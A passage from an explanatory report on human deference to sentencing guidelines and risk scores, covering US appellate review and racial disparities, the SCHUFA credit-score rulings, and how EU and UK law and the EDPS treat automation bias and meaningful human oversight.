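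After the PROTECT Act, judges went below the range on their own initiative 63% less often. Anchoring cannot easily explain this drop, because judges saw the range both before and after the act. The guidelines were also mandatory in both periods. But the act introduced *de novo* review and written reasons together, so the figures do not separate their effects. Some judges may also have worried about the new reports on their sentencing.

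The guidelines were mandatory in the *Koon* period and advisory in the *Gall* period, but appeal courts deferred to trial judges in both, and the rate of sentences below the range differed by only two percentage points. This suggests that the standard of review may matter about as much as a recommendation's formal legal force. The comparison is rough because the mix of cases changed. Immigration offences, for example, rose from 14% of cases before *Booker* to 25% afterwards.

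The change from *Booker* to *Gall* better isolates the effect of appellate review, because the guidelines were advisory in both periods. The departure rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, although *Kimbrough* gave judges a new ground for departing at the same time.

Yang found a similar pattern in about 900,000 cases after accounting for the crime, the cell in the table, the court and the defendant's background. These estimates exclude sentences reduced because the defendant helped prosecutors. Compared with the years before *Booker*, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be sentenced below the range in the period between *Booker* and *Gall*, and 15 points more likely after *Gall*. Because the analysis also controls for the year, the estimated jump at *Booker* relies on a comparison with the first 11 days of January 2005, so its exact size is less certain than one would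 expect from so many cases.

### Differences between judges

If strict review restrains judges, their personal views should affect sentences more when review is relaxed. In *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) tested this by comparing judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. Democratic appointees were more lenient, and the difference grew significantly when appeal courts reviewed departures deferentially.

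Judges appointed before the guidelines existed were also more likely to depart and gave shorter sentences, but the review standard did not significantly affect this difference. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review has less effect on judges who respect the rules less. Strict review may therefore have less influence on officials who dislike a risk-score tool.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used the random assignment of cases to compare judges within the same courthouse. Assignment to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall*. The increase reflects both advisory guidelines and looser appellate review, so only part of it may be due to review.

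An earlier study of ten Boston judges, which Yang summarises, found that they used their new freedom unevenly. Some continued to sentence below the range in about 16% of cases, while others did so more often, including one judge who did so in 53% of cases. Strict review might have kept these judges more consistent with each other, but it would not necessarily have brought their sentences closer to the right ones.

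### Racial gaps and the role of prosecutors

Yang's 2015 study found that before *Booker*, Black defendants received sentences about 2.5 months longer than those of comparable white defendants. Compared with that period, the gap was 1.6 months wider between *Booker* and *Gall* and 3.2 months wider after *Gall*. Sentences below the range became more common for both groups, but after *Gall* the increase was 2.5 percentage points smaller for Black defendants. These figures suggest that looser appellate review allowed more leniency, but that Black defendants benefited less from it.

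Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object to studies that compare defendants with the same recommended range, because the range itself depends on earlier decisions about charges, plea bargains and the facts of the crime. Suppose prosecutors charge a Black defendant with a crime whose range starts at 60 months, and charge a white defendant, for the same conduct, with one whose range starts at 40. If judges sentence each defendant at the bottom of his range, these studies find no disparity, although the Black defendant's sentence is 20 months longer. They therefore criticise the Sentencing Commission's widely reported finding that the racial gap had grown from 5.5% to 19.5%.

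Their own analysis found no change in racial disparities immediately after *Booker*. This fits poorly with Yang's estimate for the period before *Gall*, but it does not rule out a later change. Yang found the greatest widening after *Gall*. Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011) found that gaps in sentence length after *Booker* and *Gall* were generally similar to those before 2003, although Black men's odds of going to prison rose after *Gall*. The pre-2003 baseline matters because appeal courts also deferred to trial judges for most of those years. A comparison with the PROTECT Act period alone would be more likely to show a large increase.

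Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, attribute the later increase in racial disparity to mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress sets by statute and *Booker* left in place. About 30% of federal cases and nearly 70% of drug cases involved one. A prosecutor who expects a judge to go below the guideline range can instead choose a charge with a mandatory minimum. Yang found that Black defendants became more likely than similar white defendants to face minimums that limited the judge's choice. Some of the increase may therefore come from prosecutors reacting to judges' new freedom rather than from judges' own decisions.

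New judges may also behave differently. Judges appointed after *Booker* gave Black defendants 5.5 months more, relative to similar white defendants, than their colleagues did. Yang thinks the judges appointed earlier had grown used to the guidelines and kept following them. However, George W. Bush appointed almost all the new judges in the data, and the study could not rule out that his later appointees were more conservative.

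### Why it matters which decisions appeal courts review

Strict review of departures encourages judges to follow the range. Suppose a judge thinks 24 months is the right sentence, but the range starts at 30. The judge would consider a 30-month sentence a six-month error, and dislikes being reversed as much as a 20-month error. If *de novo* review creates a 40% chance of reversal, departing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20, or 8 months. That is more than six, so the judge gives 30. If deferential review lowers the chance to 10%, the expected loss is only 2 months, so the judge gives 24.

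In this model, the judge departs from the range only when the disagreement exceeds 8 months under strict review or 2 months under deferential review. Strict review therefore discourages small departures first, whether they are mistakes or good corrections. It does not stop a judge from adopting the range without considering the defendant's circumstances.

Strict review of unexamined adherence should have the opposite effect. Suppose an appeal court sent back 40% of the sentences within the range where the judge's reasons ignored the defendant's best argument. A judge who followed the range without thinking would face the same expected loss of 8 months. The judge could avoid it by addressing the argument, and would probably find some of these arguments persuasive and depart from the range. The appeal court would need to check the reasoning without penalising agreement with the range, since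 a judge who has considered the argument may still be right to follow it.

Judges can also respond to strict review by changing the calculated range. A judge who wants to give 24 months without departing from the range can make findings of fact that lower the offence level, such as that the defendant played only a minor part. Bibas and colleagues call these adjustments the most manipulable part of the guidelines, and appeal courts reviewed them deferentially. Yang found that average offence levels rose by about 1.2 after *Booker*, possibly because judges no longer needed to hold them down. Some judges who appeared to follow the range before *Booker* may therefore have disagreed with it and adjusted their findings to fit the sentence they wanted, much as Catalan prison boards reportedly update RisCanvi assessments to fit their opinions.

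### Does any court review adherence more strictly?

No federal appeal court appears to examine sentences within the range more closely than departures from it. Appeal courts could not do so before *Booker*, and *Rita* lets them presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Risk-averse judges can treat the range as what Bibas and colleagues call a "safe harbor".

The law contains weak forms of this kind of review. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge should normally explain why they reject a serious argument for leaving the range. But it allowed a shorter explanation when the judge follows the range in a typical case, and it accepted a brief one in Rita's own case. *Gall* also makes it an error to treat the guidelines as mandatory, though a judge can avoid an obvious error by calling them advisory before following them as usual.

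Where courts have mentioned closer review, it still applies to departures. In *Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court suggested that appeal courts might look harder when a judge rejects the range in an ordinary case purely on policy grounds, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012). New Jersey's appeal courts similarly defer less when a judge departs from the pretrial recommendation without explaining why.

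In practice, appeal courts may not examine either kind of sentence very closely. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, said in a Supreme Court brief that one federal appeal court had asked for nearly a decade whether a sentence's length "shocks the conscience". Gertner (2021) argues in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* that appeal courts have largely given up their role of criticising the guidelines.

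Bibas and colleagues argue for keeping the imbalance because they believe that guidelines mean little unless sentences within the range receive more deference than departures. They would instead have appeal courts look closely at factual findings that change the range significantly. This could catch errors in the calculation, like the one the judge caught with Jonathan Mercedes's pending charge, but not careless adherence to a correctly calculated range.

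### Bennett's provisional sentence

Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, proposed changing how judges prepare for the hearing. They read a presentence report that describes the offence, calculates the guideline range, and only then covers the defendant's family, health, education and work in detail. Bennett argues that seeing the range early anchors judges before they know much about the person.

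Under Bennett's proposal, the judge would read the rest of the report first and choose a provisional sentencing range. The judge would then look at the guideline range, decide how much weight it deserves and adjust the provisional figure. Bennett thinks any judge could do this without a change in the law. *Gall* requires the sentencing hearing to begin with the guideline calculation, but he thinks it does not control the order in which a judge prepares.

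He bases this on anchoring research, including experiments with legal professionals in Germany. In one mock case, a journalist asked some participants whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same about three years. The first group then gave an average sentence of 25.4 months and the second 33.4. The averages differed by 8 months, a third of the 24-month difference between the anchors. In other experiments, participants threw dice to determine the sentencing demand, and it still influenced their sentences. Experienced judges were just as susceptible and felt more certain of their decisions.

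These experiments make anchoring on the range plausible, but they do not show how much of the adherence it explains, because the law requires judges to consider the guidelines, while a dice roll deserves no weight. Bennett notes that the average federal sentence was 49 months in both the *Koon* and *Gall* periods, even though judges had more freedom in the *Gall* period. But the Commission's figures show that judges departed less often when appellate review became stricter and more often when it became more deferential, which suggests that the risk of reversal explains some of their adherence. Some judges may also follow the range because they agree with it or value uniformity.

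Bennett replies that agreement with the guidelines can't explain the pattern, because judges dislike them too much. In a 2010 survey, only 22% of judges strongly agreed that the guidelines had increased fairness. But Yang reports that 75% of judges in the same survey thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases* (Yaeger, 2021) quotes a Commission report that the guidelines still had "a substantial influence on sentences" in 2020.

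No one appears to have tested Bennett's procedure experimentally. The experiments modelled on RisCanvi give reason for caution, because judging first protected people's initial answers but did little to protect their final ones. An experienced judge could also often guess the range from the charge and criminal record before reaching the calculation.

Bennett proposes countering the range's pull by showing judges other figures after they have settled on a provisional sentence, including reoffending rates and average sentences for similar offenders. A review of negotiation research that he cites found weaker anchoring among people who had competing figures. However, recent average sentences come from judges who had also seen the guidelines, so these averages might largely repeat the same anchor. Bennett also suggests using averages from before the guidelines, which avoid this problem but are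 decades old.

A provisional sentence, written down before the judge sees the range, would at least make the range's influence measurable. Suppose a judge settles on 24 months, then sees a range starting at 36 and imposes 33. The judge has moved 9 of the 12 months towards the bottom of the range, giving it a weight of 0.75. An appeal court could ask what justified the move, which would make strict review of adherence much more practical. But Bennett describes the provisional figure as part of the judge's own preparation, so an appeal court would see it only if the judge put it on the record.

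## European and British law: what counts as human review

Under European data protection law, a decision made by a person can still count as automated if that person relied heavily enough on a score. The leading case arose from a loan refusal in Germany.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates credit scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. It uses statistics to group people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as the group did. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that the company holds data on more than 68 million people.

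A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards,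 including the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

The court's other reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation and the bank generally doesn't know how the score works.

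### How a court could prove deference

Under the ruling, the central question is how the lender behaves. If a low score almost always leads to refusal, a loan officer's signature on each refusal does not make the process human. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision at all, and that the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could show this.

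The simplest evidence of a score's influence is the refusal rate among people with low scores, but this can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 80 of them anyway because of low income or existing debts, the score changed only 16 decisions. A better test would compare similar applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, much as Albright did with bail decisions in Kentucky. If the bank lends to 70% of those just above the cut-off and 10% of those just below, the score probably matters a great deal.

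Few applicants could obtain such data. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an outsider would find it almost impossible to prove that a human really made a decision, and that a single decision rarely reveals automation bias. They consider the most practical evidence to be an expert's review of staff working conditions, including what staff knew about the tool and whether time stamps suggest that they paid too little attention. If time stamps showed that officers approved refusals eight seconds after opening the file, a court would have good reason to doubt that they had read it.

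Heavy reliance in this legal sense differs from automation bias. Article 22 would apply to a bank that draws strongly on a score even if the score is nearly always right. The bank could also avoid Article 22 without making better decisions, for instance if its officers overrode a fifth of all scores at random.

The ruling also applies less directly to some of the tools in earlier sections. It concerns a company that sells a score to others, whereas a public agency that runs its own tool both produces the score and makes the decision. The question for the agency is more directly whether its staff took a real part in the decision. Police forces and prisons mostly come under a separate EU directive, so the ruling does not settle the status of RisCanvi.

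### German courts after SCHUFA

German courts disagreed about how much a claimant had to prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg inferred in March 2025 from banks' letters and the score's commercial use that the score was a "clearly determining" factor.

Appeal courts were stricter about what counts as an automated decision. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) found no automated decision where the recipient gets the score as one criterion among several and has real room to depart from it. In January 2026, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) required the automated decision to take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. That test is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA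 ruling, since banks always stood between SCHUFA and the applicant. The Nuremberg test is closer to the ruling, but an officer who is free to depart from the score may never do so.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court followed the European test. VwGH (2026) treats profiling as an automated decision if it decisively guides what a third party does and significantly affects the person profiled as a result.

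Four people had sued SCHUFA for a fuller explanation of their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden had ordered the company to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores were decisive for anyone's contract. But the Federal Court also made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. As dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) explains, claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

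Timing is weak evidence that a bank deferred to the score, because a bank that refuses someone for being unemployed will often have requested a score the same day. The presumption makes sense mainly because applicants cannot see the bank's records. It is difficult for SCHUFA to rebut, though, because the bank also holds the best evidence against it. A dated note showing that an officer decided to refuse the loan before opening the score would be particularly strong evidence. The court did not require such notes, but the presumption gives score providers a reason to want their customers to keep them.

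*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the judgment, welcomes the easier proof but criticises the court for giving the right to a detailed explanation only to people who have suffered a concrete disadvantage. Someone planning to apply for a flat would have to wait until a landlord had turned them down before they could check how SCHUFA weighs their data.

This limit may matter less in future. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a German law taking effect on 20 November 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not someone has lost a contract. In March, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250. Mondaq reports that consumers can recalculate it themselves, so they can see what difference a mistaken entry made. Loomis could not do this with his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

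### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI tools as well as the decisions made with them. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in credit, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. These duties were due to start applying to such uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the start date now appears to be 2 December 2027.

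Article 14 requires companies that develop AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 14 also says they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

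Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article does not mention automation bias.

The act covers only AI systems, so many risk scores may not be subject to these duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's score probably falls outside the act's definition of an AI system. If so, some of the points-based tools described earlier might too. The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not it uses AI.

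### The two-person check

The act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a watch list. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, though these are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

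This rule adds scrutiny when people follow the system. Most of the rules in earlier sections add it when people depart from the system, such as Allegheny County's approval requirement for closing a flagged report. If two verifiers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them. If the second verifier trusts the first, both will confirm 20%.

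The true figure would probably lie between these extremes, because both people see the same match and can anchor on it. The article does not require either of them to describe the face or compare it with other candidates first. The check also does not catch errors of omission, since nobody verifies a match that the system failed to make.

### Why awareness is a weak duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legislative history does not explain why the article names only automation bias. Algorithm aversion, for example, could also lead someone to make a bad decision about an AI system's output.

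Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong organisation or only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls how many cases staff handle, how tired they are, what training they receive and whether anyone holds them accountable. For example, a welfare office may give caseworkers only 90 seconds per file, however well the software company designed the interface.

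Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice, and the experiments with Wisconsin's warnings suggest that a notice might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias. They also think it plausible that deployers share the duty through Article 26, because staff who have never heard of automation bias arguably lack the necessary training.

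If the law pushed providers harder, a provider worried about fines might design a system that constantly casts doubt on its own results. Staff would then reject more good advice, and the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have accepted this risk because it was less worried about human mistakes than about transferring power to machines.

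Enforcement would be difficult even under the stronger reading, because an investigator needs to know which outputs were wrong. In one example, a hiring tool counts as fair if it selects each group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the group selected most often. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the test, yet the person overseeing it might reasonably judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small. Without agreement that the output was wrong, an investigator can't show that accepting it was automation bias.

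They also criticise an exemption in Article 6. A provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk if, among other conditions, the system is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed, unless there is proper human review. The exemption is based on the assumption that people who have finished an assessment can resist later advice, but many participants in the experiments modelled on RisCanvi gave up a correct judgment after seeing a wrong one. The exemption leaves a smaller gap for risk scores than for other tools, because a system on the act's list of high-risk uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

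### Leaving the details to technical standards

European standards bodies are drafting technical standards to help providers comply with the act. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to require attention to current research on how people use AI, and to cover biases other than automation bias. Such a clause would let the duty change as evidence accumulates, which is useful because researchers still disagree about what works. A radiology tool and a benefits tool could also need different safeguards. Laux and Ruschemeier prefer standards to an amendment partly because they think an amendment is unlikely.

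They think the best approach might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally before relying on it, but they expect few to want to pay for this. A checklist of known causes of automation bias and their remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper. They acknowledge that industry can capture the standards process. A vague reference to the latest research could also let a provider cite whichever study favours its existing design.

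Compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that staff can be fully trained and aware of automation bias yet rely on the score to decide almost every case. Those decisions could still count as automated under Article 22.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act does not specify how much involvement is enough, but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

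Unlike EU law, British law now permits most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These particular safeguards do not apply if human involvement was meaningful, so an agency has an incentive to overstate its staff's role.

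In its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the previous law, the ICO says reviewers should have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation, and should weigh it against other information instead of applying it routinely. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

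An agency that requires staff to give reasons only when they reject the tool's recommendation would struggle to meet this standard, because it would have no written explanations for the cases in which they agreed. Privacy International's complaint about IPIC concerns this practice.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common misconceptions, including that a process is not automated as long as a person supervises it. The paper proposes a presumption of automation where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the organisation should apply the same safeguards as if the system acted alone.

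The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives as one example HART, a machine-learning tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but the frequent agreement it cites is not enough to show that bias was the cause.

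England's exam grading in 2020 illustrates why reviewers need the authority to make changes. When students could not sit exams, the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm worked, so it could not have corrected any errors its members found.

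In May 2026, the EDPS turned the paper into a list of practical measures, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, but it is far more concrete than the AI Act:

- **Authority:** The job description says that staff can override the system, and staff can stop it entirely without fear of reprisal.
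- **Time:** Each person has a maximum workload per shift and does no other tasks while overseeing the system.
- **Information:** Staff see a plain-language explanation and a measure of the system's confidence.
- **Logs:** The organisation records and analyses every override, and audits a sample of all decisions, such as 10%.
- **Error detection:** Managers track how many errors staff catch and regularly plant false results to test them.

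Planted errors matter most for automation bias because the organisation knows they are wrong. If it inserts 50 wrong scores and staff reject 30, the over-reliance rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The organisation should also check how staff treat correct scores, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and managers must remove them before they affect anyone.

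The checklist also proposes testing how staff decide without the system, which would show whether they still have the skill to notice its mistakes.

The checklist calls for analysis of every override but only a sample of acceptances. This might discourage overrides and so work against the checklist's purpose, unless managers make clear that they are studying the system and not looking for someone to blame. Auditing both at the same rate would avoid the problem.

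### The rules and the three safeguards

The texts differ most in how they treat review. None of them requires officials to record a judgment before they see the score.

| Rule or guidance | Judgment before the score | Recorded reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required | Not required, though notes can help show who really decided | Human intervention and a right to contest, for permitted automated decisions |
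| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not required | No general duty to write reasons, though another article gives some people a right to an explanation | Competent oversight, but no second reviewer |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Not required | Not specified | Two people must separately confirm a match |
| UK act and ICO guidance | Not required | Not required by the act, but reviewers may need to show that they assessed the output | Human intervention and a right to contest, if involvement was not meaningful |
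| EDPS checklist | Not required, but staff take occasional tests without the system | Justification traceable for every decision | Independent second reviewer for high-impact decisions, audits and planted errors |

The checklist comes closest to combining recorded reasons with stricter review, but it has the least legal force. The second reviewer is supposed to work independently, but the checklist does not specify whether that person should see the score or the first reviewer's conclusion before examining the case. An agency could fill this gap by hiding both until the second reviewer has recorded a view.

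### Can oversight rules protect a flawed tool?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on presenting risk scores, argues that oversight rules can make flawed or controversial tools seem acceptable. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. An agency can still answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of the tool or the company that sold it.

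The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in State v. Loomis somewhat fits this pattern. The court accepted a secret calculation that nobody had yet validated for Wisconsin, partly because it expected judges to use their discretion.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

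The evidence for Green's first claim is mixed. Allegheny County's call screeners often compensated for wrong scores, and teams in Larimer County appear to have used scores better than a fixed rule would have. People can sometimes provide useful oversight, especially when they have information the tool lacks. This weakens the case for giving up on human review, but the same kind of review seems to work in one office and fail in another, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

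Johann Laux takes an intermediate position in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. His principles come from democratic theory and include collective decisions and limited terms of office. An agency might rotate its reviewers and have several decide together, so that no single person's habits determine the outcome.

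A democratic vote can settle whether a community wants a tool, but it can't show whether staff will notice the tool's mistakes. Kentucky's legislature passed its bail reform almost unanimously, and its members could hardly have known that judges would gradually return to their old habits.

European rules already cover a small part of Green's proposal. The EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that organisations should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act requires certain deployers to describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment before using a high-risk system. A description doesn't show that the measures work, but an agency could test them before launch by planting errors in old cases and checking how many its staff catch. If staff missed most of the errors, the agency would have little basis for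 presenting human review as a safeguard.
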